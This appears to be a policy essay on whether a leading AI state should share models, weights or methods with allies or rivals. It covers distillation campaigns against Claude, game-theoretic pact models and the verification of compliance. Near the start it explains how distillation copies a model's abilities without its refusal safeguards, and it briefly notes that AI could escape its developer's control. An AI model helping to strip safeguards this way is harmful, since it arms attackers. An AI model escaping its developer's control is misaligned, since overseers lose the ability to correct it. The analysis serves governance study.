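The practice grew quickly in 2026. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put the total for Alibaba alone at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China, but withdrawing access is hard if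 the user can return under a different name. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

Anthropic also found in its own experiments that distillation spreads abilities beyond the subject of the answers. A student model can become more useful for biological or cyber attacks even if the answers it learns from hardly mention those subjects. The student does not get the safeguards that make Claude refuse dangerous requests. So a leader cannot prevent dangerous leaks just by blocking questions about weapons.

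Tighter limits on who may use a model seem to work better. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. A model on general sale is harder to protect. In a joint warning in September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said that Moonshot AI had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. The three agencies call it the core of these companies' strategy and say it greatly shortens development. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, argues that distilled answers mainly get a model started, and that the large gains come later, when the model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its own successes. That stage uses no outputs from other models. DeepSeek trained one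 reasoning model without the initial examples, though less efficiently. If American companies cut off access completely, Chinese companies could pay Chinese experts to write examples, which would be slower and more expensive.

The history of the gap between the two countries gives the sceptics some support. On an index that combines more than 50 tests, the best Chinese model was about 26 points behind the best American one in September 2023 and only about 3 points behind in January 2025, according to SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*. Most of the narrowing came before the huge campaigns of 2026, though earlier distillation may have gone unnoticed. SCSP, a US think tank, wants stronger defences against distillation, but it cautions that the narrowing does not show what caused it. The counts of exchanges don't show the cause either, because they measure how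 much companies collected, not how much their models improved.

Chinese commentators reject the accusation of theft. In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calls distillation a common technique and the charges an attempt to "kick away the ladder". A sharing pact would have to settle this dispute by stating whether members may train on the outputs of each other's models.

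Military researchers are interested in distillation too. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese papers, including one by members of a Chinese army unit who distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models that summarised computer code about as well as the original. Cheung considers distillation important to Chinese AI but not decisive. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence as a whole, which suggests that access to a model can help a capable follower build a similar one sooner, and that ending the access later does not undo the gain.

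Access can also expose the recipient's secrets. Moonshot AI secretly passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, and Anthropic could see surveillance data submitted by a user probably linked to the Chinese army. A government that accepted access under a pact would know that the leader might see its requests, so it would hesitate to use the model for its most sensitive military work. It could do that work in private if it had the weights.

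### Example: a method that halves the cost of training

Suppose training a new frontier model takes as much computing as 720,000 chips can do in a month. The leading state has 120,000 chips and needs 6 months, while the follower has 40,000 and needs 18. A laboratory in the leading state then finds a method that halves the computing required, so the leader can finish in 3 months. The next model will need twice as much computing as this one.

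The leader's government can keep the discovery secret, give the follower access to the new model, hand over the model's weights, or share the method itself.

| What the follower receives | When it can use a model this good | How long it needs to train the next model itself | What it keeps if the pact ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | After 18 months | 36 months | Nothing |
| Access to the model | After 3 months | 36 months, or less with distillation | Saved outputs |
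| The model's weights | After 3 months | 36 months, or less with distillation | This model |
| The method | After 9 months | 18 months | The method, for every later model |

The follower can catch up as soon as the leader finishes training if the leader shares either access to the model or its weights. With access, the model runs on the leader's chips, which leaves the leader fewer for its own work. With the weights, the follower runs the model on its own chips, which leaves it fewer for training a new one. The weights may also contain clues to the leader's method if that method changed the model's structure.

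The method takes longer to help the follower but helps more in the end. It cuts the training time for the follower's next model from 36 months to 18. Without the method, the follower would still need 24 months even if distillation saved it a third of the computing. The leader also can't take the method back once the follower's engineers have learned it.

Sharing the method also changes the race. Without the discovery, the leader would have finished 12 months ahead of the follower. If it keeps the method secret, its lead grows to 15 months, which may frighten the follower. If it shares the method, the lead shrinks to 6 months, and both states reach more powerful AI sooner than they would have without the discovery. Clare and colleagues argue that cheaper training can speed up progress at the frontier, whereas making finished models cheaper to run can spread the benefits without speeding up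 that progress as much. A leader that wants to slow the race would do better to share discoveries that make finished models cheaper to run.

The best choice also depends on who receives the help. The method is nearly useless to an ally with 2,000 chips, which would still need 15 years to train the model. But those chips could run more than 300 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3, so the ally would gain far more from the weights or from access. A rival with 40,000 chips could use the method to compete for years.

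## When will a leader keep sharing and a follower keep holding back?

A follower that has learned the leader's training methods can go on competing for years after a pact ends. Stafford and Trager argue that this ability, which seems a good reason not to share the methods, can hold a pact together, because a leader that stopped sharing would face a rival that could still race. They use a formal model to work out when that threat is strong enough. Their 2022 draft is marked not to be cited without permission, and GovAI, which hosts it, lists no later version.

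### The rules of the model

Two states compete over an unlimited number of periods. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, and each discovery adds one unit to it. A state reaches transformative AI at a certain level of knowledge, but neither state knows that level until one of them reaches it. The right-hand column of the table gives the values in the paper's main example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
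|---|---|---|
| *G* | The knowledge gap: how many units the leader has that the follower lacks | 1, 2, 3 or more |
| *ν* | The chance that a state doing research makes a discovery in a given period | 0.4 |
| *θ* | The chance that a discovery beyond the existing frontier brings transformative AI | 0.1 |
| *φ* | The chance that a state doing research causes a failure in a given period | *λφ* = 0.25 |
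| *λ* | What each failure costs each state, whoever caused it | (see *φ*) |
| *α* | The total value of one unit of knowledge per period | 0.9 |
| *τ* | The winner's gain in every period after transformative AI | 1 |
| *κ* | The loser's loss in every period after transformative AI | 4 |
| *δ* | The discount factor: how much a payoff next period is worth compared with the same payoff now | 0.95 |
| (none) | The cost of doing research for one period | 1 |

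Each period has four steps:

1. Each state decides whether to do research.
2. Both states learn who has made a discovery and who has caused a failure.
3. They learn whether anyone has reached transformative AI. If so, neither state makes any further moves.
4. If the race is still open and one state is ahead, it decides how much of its extra knowledge to give the other: none, some or all.

A failure is harm from the first use of a new design, such as an accident that damages the world economy. The follower doesn't run this risk when it uses knowledge the leader shares, because the leader has already tried it out.

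The states split the value of what they both know, and the leader keeps the full value of what only it knows. Suppose the leader has 12 units and the follower has 10. With *α* at 0.9, each state earns 0.45 per period from every common unit, or 4.5 from all 10. The leader earns another 1.8 from its two extra units, for a total of 6.3. If it shares one of them, its income falls to 5.85 and the follower's rises to 4.95, so the leader loses exactly what the follower gains.

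### The terms of the pact

Under the pact, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older unit of knowledge, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the discovery that brings transformative AI to itself. If the leader makes a discovery and shares nothing, or if the follower does any research, the pact ends and the states go back to competing permanently. Game theorists call this threat a grim trigger. Static models can't include it because states choose only once in them.

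The leader can be certain it will reach transformative AI first, and the follower gets a growing body of knowledge without paying for research. Both also have fewer failures.

The threat has to be believable, and that depends on what the follower would do without a pact. If each unit of knowledge is valuable enough, the follower keeps doing research however far behind it falls, because catching up on the leader's old discoveries is worth the effort. Stafford and Trager call this a Perpetual Race. If knowledge is worth less, the follower drops out once it is too far behind, which they call a Limited Race.

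### Too far behind, or close enough to worry the leader

In the model, when the everyday benefits of AI are small, a race is easiest to avoid if the leader is far ahead. The paper's name for this is the Hopeless Laggard effect. The follower gives up because it has little chance of winning and not much to gain from research along the way.

With the example's other values, this happens when *α* is below about 0.33. In each period, research gives the follower a 40% chance of a unit that adds *α*/2 to its payoff in every later period. After discounting, that chance is worth 3.8*α*. Research reduces the follower's payoff by 1, and its own failures reduce it by another 0.25 on average. A distant follower therefore stops when 3.8*α* is less than 1.25, and the leader doesn't need to offer it anything.

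When *α* is between about 0.33 and 0.5, a distant follower keeps experimenting unless the leader shares something with it. The leader is willing to share, even though the follower has no real chance of winning, because the follower's experiments would cause failures that hurt the leader too. Catastrophic AI risk strengthens this motive.

Above 0.5, the leader prefers to keep its discoveries and accept the failures unless it also fears losing the race. The follower then has to be close enough to frighten the leader, but far enough behind to prefer the pact to its chance of overtaking. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. They find, partly by proof and partly by computing many cases, that it arises when discoveries come often, each is unlikely to bring transformative AI, the everyday benefits are in a middle range and the prize is large. If *α* rises to 1.2 in the example, there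 is no gap at which both states want the pact.

### The example worked through

The table below applies the paper's rules to its main example, where *α* is 0.9. Payoffs are discounted totals in units of one period's research cost, and they exclude what each state's existing knowledge would earn if nothing changed. The leader's figures apply just after a discovery, when it decides whether to share. If it withholds, the race starts with a gap one unit wider.

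| Gap under the pact | Follower's chance of winning if it starts a race | Follower keeps the pact | Follower races | Leader shares | Leader withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −2.4 | 1.7 | 28.2 | 24.9 |
| 2 | 24% | −2.4 | −4.7 | 28.2 | 27.3 |
| 3 | 17% | −2.4 | −8.2 | 28.2 | 28.7 |
| 4 | 12% | −2.4 | −10.2 | 28.2 | 29.5 |

The pact works only at a gap of 2. At a gap of 1, the follower has a 35% chance of winning and prefers that chance to the pact. At a gap of 2, its chance falls to 24% and both sides prefer the pact, though the leader does so only narrowly. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win anyway that it would rather keep its discoveries to itself.

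The follower's payoff from the pact is negative because it is certain to lose in the end. It accepts because racing would leave it worse off, and it would probably still lose.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper about controls built into AI chips, suggests judging an agreement by how much a state can raise its chance of winning the race by breaking it first. In the example, a follower that breaks the pact at a gap of 2 raises its chance from zero to 24%, while a leader that breaks it lowers its own from 100% to about 83%. The leader is tempted to break the pact because sharing reduces its income, which a test based only on the chance of winning would not measure.

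If the penalty for losing is only 1 per period instead of 4, the follower is easier to satisfy. Even at a gap of 1, it gets 23.5 from the pact and 21.0 from racing. But the leader has less reason to fear losing, and at that gap it gets 29.4 from withholding and only 28.2 from sharing. It would withhold at every larger gap too, so no pact is possible.

One reason Clare and colleagues list for sharing AI's benefits is that it can calm a race by making defeat less painful. This works best when both states are deciding whether to hold back. In Stafford and Trager's pact, only the follower holds back, and the leader shares its AI advances in return because it fears losing. If defeat were less painful, the leader would be willing to share less.

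The pact also does little to delay transformative AI. Under the pact, the leader has a 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 chance of reaching it in each period, so it takes 25 periods on average, compared with about 23.5 in a race from a gap of 2. The pact improves safety more, because one state experiments for 25 periods instead of two states for 23.5 each, which cuts the expected number of failures by nearly half. Stafford and Trager suggest that a pact would also relieve the pressure to cut corners, but their model does not let either state spend more on safety or go more slowly, so their calculations do not include this. They add that for the most dangerous technologies a total ban on research might be better for humanity.

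A pact becomes harder to sustain as transformative AI gets closer. If each discovery had a 20% chance of bringing it, the average wait would be 12.5 periods and only a gap of 3 would work. At 30%, the wait would be about 8 periods and no gap would work. The follower has less time to benefit from shared knowledge before it loses, so it will give up racing only if the gap is larger, but the leader still won't share if the gap exceeds 3.

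The paper does not say how long a period lasts. A discount factor of 0.95 seems reasonable if a period is a year, but then transformative AI would be 25 years away. If a period is a month, transformative AI would be about two years away, but the states would have to value a payoff a year from now at only 54% of the same payoff today. Governments that expect transformative AI within a few years and care about the long term are therefore in a harder position than the states in the example.

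### Hidden research and hidden discoveries

In the basic model, each state sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also study two versions in which one state can hide something.

In the first version, the follower can do research in secret while still receiving knowledge from the leader. Using its discoveries openly would reveal the secret research, as would a failure. The follower may overtake the leader if the secret work goes well, and otherwise it is no further behind than when the pact began.

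For some parameter values, the follower gains by cheating, and a leader that foresees this never agrees to share. The follower stays honest, even though the leader cannot check, when transformative AI is many periods away or when failures are likely or severe. It may do so even without fear of exposure, because a follower that already receives the leader's older discoveries may not think its own research is worth paying for.

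That conclusion depends on secret research being expensive. A follower that could copy a stronger model cheaply through distillation would have less to lose by cheating. The paper acknowledges that small, secret tests might also carry less risk of a failure than it assumes, but expects the overall result to hold.

In the second version, the follower cannot tell whether the leader has made a discovery, so the leader shares one unit every *K* periods, whether or not it has discovered anything since the last transfer. The follower can check that the leader has kept to this schedule. Stafford and Trager find that such a pact can work when discoveries are neither too rare nor too frequent, moderately valuable, and individually unlikely to bring transformative AI.

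But a fixed schedule can break down by chance. Suppose *K* is 3 and the probability of a discovery is 0.4 per period. The leader makes no discovery in about 22% of three-period intervals, and the gap shrinks by one each time. If the gap closes, the leader may have nothing to hand over when the next transfer is due. The follower can't tell whether the leader is unlucky or cheating, so the pact ends. If the leader is lucky instead, the gap may grow until the leader no longer wants to share.

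Fudenberg and Koh are less optimistic about secrecy. They model two companies that can race or match their pace to progress in safety, and each company's new models stay hidden from the other for a fixed time before release. When the risk of disaster is moderate, the companies hold back only if that delay is short enough, because a longer one lets a company that cheats build a larger lead before its rival responds. The results differ mainly because Stafford and Trager's follower has already conceded the prize, so it loses little if the leader is secretly closer to winning, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies both still want to be ahead.

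### Why money can fail where knowledge works

The leader could also pay the follower to stay out of the race. The leader would then keep all its knowledge, and its lead would grow with each discovery. Stafford and Trager find that for some parameter values this deal works when sharing knowledge does not. The growing lead also makes an unexpected event less likely to tempt the follower back into the race.

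The growing lead can also destroy the deal. Suppose a follower 6 units behind would give up even if the leader shared nothing. Once the gap reaches 6, the leader has no reason to keep sharing. At a gap of 5, the follower knows that one more discovery will end the sharing, and if discoveries come quickly, it does better to start racing at once. The leader expects this, so at a gap of 4 it sees little point in sharing to delay a race that is coming anyway. The follower expects that too, and the same reasoning continues back to the beginning, so neither state has a reason to make the deal.

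Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap stays constant. In the paper's computations, sharing knowledge works and paying money fails when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. If discoveries are slow, however, the payments may last so long that the follower is happy to take them.

Research on nuclear bargaining has found something similar. Spaniel's *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (2019) models whether one state can permanently buy out another's weapons programme. *Bargaining over Proliferation*, a short explanation of this theory by Game Theory 101, notes that a state with a credible threat to build a bomb can win concessions, while one that finds the bomb too expensive may get none. *Bargaining Over the Bomb* (2016), a talk summary from Stanford FSI, says that states may build weapons even when offered a good deal if they expect to lose the ability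 to build them later. A follower in an AI alliance is in the same position if it accepts shared advances while the gap widens.

### Is access closer to knowledge or to money?

A leader today would probably find it easiest to share access to its models. Stafford and Trager mention access in a footnote as another way to compensate the follower, but do not analyse it. Access could fail for the same reason as money, though this is an inference from their results. A follower that uses the leader's model gets much of the benefit of its discoveries without learning how to make them, so the gap in knowledge grows.

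Suppose the two states in the worked example start at a gap of 2, and the leader grants access to one unit after each discovery. By its second discovery, which comes after five periods on average, the leader would be 4 units ahead in know-how and would do better to break the pact. It could also withdraw the access it had already granted. A follower that foresaw this would race from the start.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on how the United States could trade AI benefits for other states' cooperation, lists the power to cut off access at any time as a way for the leader to protect its position. That power also makes the leader's promise to keep sharing less believable. As a remedy, the essay suggests that China could halt its frontier programme without dismantling it and restart if the United States broke the agreement. This would preserve some of the threat that shared knowledge provides,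 but the threat would weaken as the halted programme lost staff and fell behind.

Unlike money, model access can let the follower learn from the leader, for instance through distillation. A leader that blocked all such learning would protect its lead but remove one of its own reasons to keep the pact. The leader could instead combine access to its newest model with scheduled transfers of older methods, which would keep the follower able to race.

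### A follower that wants to catch up

The follower in Stafford and Trager's pact accepts that the leader will win. A great power might refuse to accept this however far behind it is, even if the model implies that accepting would serve its interests.

Fudenberg and Koh describe cooperation between companies that share nothing. The risk of disaster depends only on how far the most advanced model is ahead of safety. In their cooperative outcome, a company that is behind races until it catches up. The leader may first advance to a point it chooses, and then it waits. Once the two companies are level and safety has caught up with them, they advance only as fast as safety allows. The threat of an all-out race can keep both to this pace.

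The two models therefore lead to opposite advice about the gap between leader and follower. Stafford and Trager want to preserve it, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's cooperative outcome closes it. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about which systems are dangerous. If every developer's experiments can cause a disaster, a follower that catches up through its own research adds to the risk, but if only the most advanced system is dangerous, a follower can catch up without adding to the risk. Both assumptions are probably partly true, because any project that reaches a dangerous level could produce an AI that escapes its developer's control.

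In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader has to give up its lead, and it does so only if the danger is high enough and safety is not too far behind. The model is about companies, but they think its results might also apply to the United States and China.

### Trusting the winner afterwards

In Stafford and Trager's model, the race ends when someone reaches transformative AI. The winner then receives a prize, and the loser takes a fixed loss in every later period. In reality, the winner would decide how to treat the loser, and the follower would have to guess what the winner would do before agreeing to hold back.

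Whether the pact works can depend on that guess. In the worked example, if the follower expects harsher treatment than before and its expected loss rises from 4 per period to more than about 5.8, it would race at a gap of 2. Since the leader won't share at a gap of 3, no pact would be possible. If the leader could instead convince the follower to expect a loss of only about 2, the follower would accept a pact even at a gap of 1. The leader would still be willing to share because it would still fear losing the race itself. But it gains so little from the pact at that gap that the pact would be worthwhile only if it gave up no more than about 0.4 per period for the follower's benefit after winning.

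The winner might be willing to promise not to attack or coerce the loser, but it could break that promise. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) study how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they identify two problems. First, the promise has to keep binding the country after it has become much stronger. A penalty that looks severe today may be trivial to a country that AI has made enormously rich. Second, governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them. An adversary may believe today's leaders and still fear their successors, or fear how overwhelming power would change today's leaders.

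Most ways of making a promise believable suffer from these problems. A state that breaks its word usually damages its reputation, but American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to. Making a large sacrifice in advance does not help either, because a government that planned to dominate its rivals would make the same sacrifice. It has the most to gain if they leave it alone until it wins.

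Patell and Guest find escrow more promising. A third party would hold something valuable and return it only if the United States kept its promise. The United States could keep many AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. But it is hard to know how many chips would be enough, and a state with powerful AI might be able to take them back by force. If the escrow had an end date, a patient aggressor could wait until then. Patell and Guest think a US government would be very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today.

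Sharing alliances look more hopeful when the follower is unsure what will happen. It may doubt that AI can give anyone overwhelming power, or expect to catch up later. Partial reassurance could then be enough to keep it holding back, as in the worked example, where the follower does not need to trust the winner completely and only has to expect a loss below a certain level.

A follower that cannot trust the winner has options the model leaves out, including sabotage and war. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence would make war between great powers more likely, because it would promise the winner a decisive military advantage. A pact that guarantees the leader's victory could alarm the follower for the same reason. *Sharing the AI Windfall* warns that China might attack American data centres if it expected to be left with nothing, and suggests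 that the United States may have to share real power, such as a say in how its most advanced models are used. The follower would then rely less on the winner's goodwill, provided that the winner could not take that power away.

### Other states and other kinds of knowledge

The model has two states, but a real pact would have to deal with others. If a third state stays outside and continues to race, the follower's restraint no longer guarantees the leader's victory, and a second research programme can still fail. The leader would then offer less in return for the follower's restraint. Stafford and Trager give the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as an example of a similar bargain among many states, but that bargain was between two groups, one of which already had the bomb.

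The model also treats AI research as a single line of equally valuable discoveries, each building on the last, so a leader could satisfy a sharing pact by passing on one discovery at a time. Real discoveries differ greatly in value, and a leader could comply with an agreement by sharing only those it no longer needed. Stafford and Trager suggest requiring the leader to share everything up to a certain date, or to release particular milestones on a schedule. A date would be easier to check than milestones, but a fixed delay could mean a small difference in capability one year and a very large one the next.

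No one can be sure how large the gap is, either. In the example, a difference of one unit determines whether the pact holds. If each state overestimates its own position, the leader may think the follower is too far behind to be worth sharing with, while the follower thinks it is close enough to win.

In the model, each state also has the same chance of a discovery, but in reality the leader may have far more chips. A follower with less compute would pose less of a threat at any gap, so the leader might have to share chips as well as knowledge to make its promise believable.

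Some knowledge reaches the follower without any pact. In the illustrative calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, 81% of the follower's progress at the start comes from ideas that spread from the leader. Such a follower already gets part of what the leader would share in exchange for the follower's restraint, so the leader would have to offer something that does not leak.

The states care only about their own payoffs, so the model leaves out hostility, which changes how a follower behaves. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. The leader may then get some restraint without sharing its advances. It has the most reason to share with a capable and hostile follower, but that follower is also the least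 likely to believe that the leader will treat it well after winning.

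## What would tempt members to cheat, free-ride or leak?

In the worked example, the leader only slightly preferred the pact to withholding its discoveries. A modest opportunity to cheat, or a modest extra drawback to cooperating, could therefore end a pact.

### Keeping the best model back

A leader can appear to honour a pact by sharing a good model while keeping a better one for itself. American companies could already do this. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Some of the debate inside the companies is about whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only internally. If they did, outsiders would know even less about how far ahead the leader was.

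Companies disclose some of their hidden models. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Zvi, 2026) points out that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 refers to two internal models. Outsiders can also learn about a hidden model when its owner does something remarkable with it. Mathematicians learned what Anthropic's unreleased research model could do when an employee used it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. But a company that uses a hidden model to build its successor leaves no such public trace, and that is the use a rival has most reason to fear.

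Goldstein and Salib's joint laboratory is meant to prevent such concealment. A less drastic remedy is for the pact to cover every model a member has trained, on sale or not, and to let an outsider inspect internal records. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has tried a version of this. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), Anthropic gave the reviewers a draft of an internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic's report relied on internal tests and monitoring that the public cannot see.

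But Anthropic agreed to that review, and a leader that wanted to cheat could leave its best model out of the evidence. Allies might accept this risk, but China would probably want to examine the training records itself, and would learn from them much of what the United States most wants to hide.

### Proving compliance without giving away secrets

States spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016. Rivals could often keep the same balance of power more cheaply by agreeing to arm less, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in. But inspectors also see other things, such as where a base is weak or how many weapons it holds.

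A workable deal therefore needs checks that are good enough to make cheating unattractive but don't reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather attack or arm than keep the deal.

A simplified version of their model shows how the requirements can conflict. A secret weapons programme costs a state 1 per period and has a 10% chance of success. Success is worth 30 more than being caught and punished, so one period of cheating brings an expected gain of 0.1 × 30 − 1 = 2. Keeping the deal is worth 5 more than being punished, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of losing the deal reaches 40%. Success accounts for 10 of those percentage points, because a successful programme reveals itself. To add the other 30, inspectors must catch at least a third of the programmes that have not yet succeeded. If the state can safely open only enough sites for inspectors to catch a quarter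 of them, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict, two states could always reach a deal by making inspections more thorough, however tempting it was to cheat.

The study's historical cases fit the argument. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s even though it had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, because Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might expose its military weaknesses, while France refused to trust Germany without them. The great powers did limit large warships, which spies could count. The three arms races in the study account for almost 40% of world military spending over two centuries.

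The huge data centres behind frontier models are hard to hide, but a single one may serve commercial, intelligence and military users. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) warns that an inspector who checks the size of a training run might also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing power and which sites do secret work. Some AI capabilities would lose their value if a state declared them. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) notes that rivals could use a list of a state's cyber weapons to prepare defences, whereas counting explosives does not reduce their number.

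Better monitoring technology may not help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a tool that improves checking can also improve espionage. Daley fears a spiral in which a state worried about spying restricts access, its rival becomes less certain that it is complying, and the rival's politicians demand even more access. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. They eventually banned tests everywhere except underground, where a ban would have required inspections.

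Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about a ban on superintelligence. They expect that states could keep the data centres for such a project separate from the computers that run military AI, so inspectors would discover little beyond the project itself. They concede that their case would weaken if developers needed much less compute or could spread training over many sites.

Their argument helps a leader check that a follower is holding back. It is much less help to a follower checking whether the leader has shared its best model, because that model is itself the secret. Daley's proposal of "filterability" is more promising for that purpose. Inspection tools would answer one question, such as whether a training run exceeded a limit, and the inspected state could verify that they collected nothing else. Researchers have reduced the leakage of other information in six narrowly defined tasks,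 but Daley calls it conjecture that the approach would work against a hostile state. Allies need it less because they are unlikely to bomb each other's data centres, though they would still worry about commercial secrets.

### Checks that have to get faster

Checks that are adequate when an agreement begins may become inadequate later. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, models two rival countries that stop building more capable AI but continue safety research and keep installing chips. The example assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that cheated on the first day would need 12 months to match the leader's model, but if it complied for two years and then cheated, it would need only 5.7 months, even though the gap between the models had not changed. The longer the agreement lasts, the less time the leader has to discover cheating and restart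 its own programme.

In the example, each country gets 2.5 from an agreement that holds, 3.2 if it cheats and gets away with it, and 1.0 from an open race. A country caught cheating in time ends up in the race. Inspectors therefore need to catch about 32% of cheats in time, because at that rate cheating is worth about 2.5 on average, the same as complying. As the available time shrinks, inspectors have to work faster, which costs more. Neither country will pay more than 1.5, its gain from avoiding the race.

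| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Average months inspectors may take to find a secret programme | Cost of checks to each country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 22 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 19 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 15 | 1.80 |

The checks become too expensive after 18.9 months. If they cost half as much, the agreement could last until month 31.8, and if they cost twice as much, it could not begin. A verified promise by both countries to do the same safety research would extend the agreement to month 25.5, because a safer agreement is more worth keeping. The countries could also schedule an earlier restart.

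The dates depend on invented payoffs. They also reflect only the monetary cost of checks, not the secrets that checks expose, so the problem Coe and Vaynman describe would probably shorten the agreement further.

A more dangerous race does not always make an agreement easier to keep. If a race carried an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in the paper's main scenario, a leader that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than restart. The rival would know this, so the threat to restart would not deter it. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race safer. The agreement could then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

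The time a cheater needs to catch up matters most for a pact in which both states pause. In Stafford and Trager's pact, the leader keeps advancing, so a follower that cheats has further to go. Sharing can still shorten the time it needs. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up at the start, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A leader that shares chips to make its promises believable therefore has less time to respond if the follower breaks its promises.

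### Letting the largest ally pay

Allies have less to fear from each other's cheating but more reason to leave the work to someone else. Suppose a safety research programme costs 10 and is worth 12 to a large ally and 6 to each of two small ones. The large ally gains 2 by paying for the research alone. Neither small ally would pay 10 for something worth 6 to it, but each gets the results free and gains 6, three times as much as the large ally.

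In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) explain free-riding with the idea of a public good, which benefits everyone who shares a goal whether or not they paid for it. Their theory predicts that the largest member will pay more than its share and that the alliance will produce too little of the good. For example, a research programme that costs 10 might be worth 8 to a large ally and 4 to each of two small ones. It would be worth 16 to the three together, but none would fund it alone because it costs more than any one of them would gain.

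Splitting the cost in proportion to the benefits solves both problems. If the large ally pays 5 and the small ones 2.5 each, all three gain from both programmes. Olson and Zeckhauser stress that the allies must split the cost of each additional unit this way, or each will stop contributing too soon.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested their theory of alliances on NATO members' military spending in 1964. Larger economies tended to spend a larger share of their national product on defence. The United States spent 9.0%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The pattern was far from perfect. Portugal, one of the poorest members, spent 7.7%, largely because it was fighting to keep its colonies. Zeckhauser later cited Portugal as an exception and added that the largest member can sometimes press its partners to spend more.

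Later research gives the theory weaker support. *Free-riding in alliances*, a study of NATO from 1956 to 1988, found that most of the smaller allies free-rode, but the smallest were no worse than the others. Josh Alley examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with small economies free-ride, according to PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances*. Statecraft Lab (2021) suggests that this is because allies bargain over contributions and because the security an alliance provides may not be a pure public good.

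In a military alliance, a large member can hardly threaten to abandon a small one that doesn't pay, because their common enemy would benefit. In an AI alliance, the leader can more easily threaten to withdraw a member's access to a model, since the other members would keep theirs. It can therefore make access conditional on money or staff for safety research, although allies that have been cut off may be reluctant to depend on the same supplier again. But the leader can't withhold the lower risk of a catastrophe, which benefits everyone whether or not they contribute.

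Private benefits also reduce the temptation to free-ride. An ally has more reason to fund safety research that also makes its own models more useful, just as Portugal had its own reasons to maintain an army. But such research does less to slow a race.

### More members, more leaks

Nobody knows the true rates at which members of a pact would leak what they receive, but suppose, as an illustration, that each has a 5% chance of leaking each year and that leaks in different countries are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* members leaks in a given year is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, or about 10% for two members and 34% for eight. Over three years, it rises to 26% and 71%.

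A thief will also look for the weakest member. If one of the eight has a 20% chance of a leak each year and the rest have 5%, the chance of at least one leak rises to 44%. If all eight cut their risk to 1%, their combined risk would be about 8%, lower than that of two careless members. How well members protect the material can matter more than how many there are. A leader could refuse to share weights or training methods until a member met its security standards, and offer access to the models in the meantime.

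A thief may work for the company that built the model. In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology firms. A jury convicted him in January 2026. Vetting can fail to catch such insiders, as it did with the spies in the atomic bomb project. A pact would also have to protect accounts as well as files, because someone with access to a model can train another model on its outputs, a method called distillation.

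A leak is worse for some pacts than for others. If an ally loses a training method to China, the leader's advantage over China shrinks. In a pact that includes China, China already has the method, and the danger is that it will reach a third state or a criminal group outside the pact. *Agreements Have a Clock* suggests how much the first kind of leak matters. It calculates that halving the rate at which ideas spread from leader to follower lengthens the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, roughly what chip restrictions aim to do, lengthens it only to 13.3.

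### Advances that governments do not own

Private companies hold most American AI advances. A president who has promised an advance to another state must buy it from the company, persuade the company to give it up, or order the company to hand it over.

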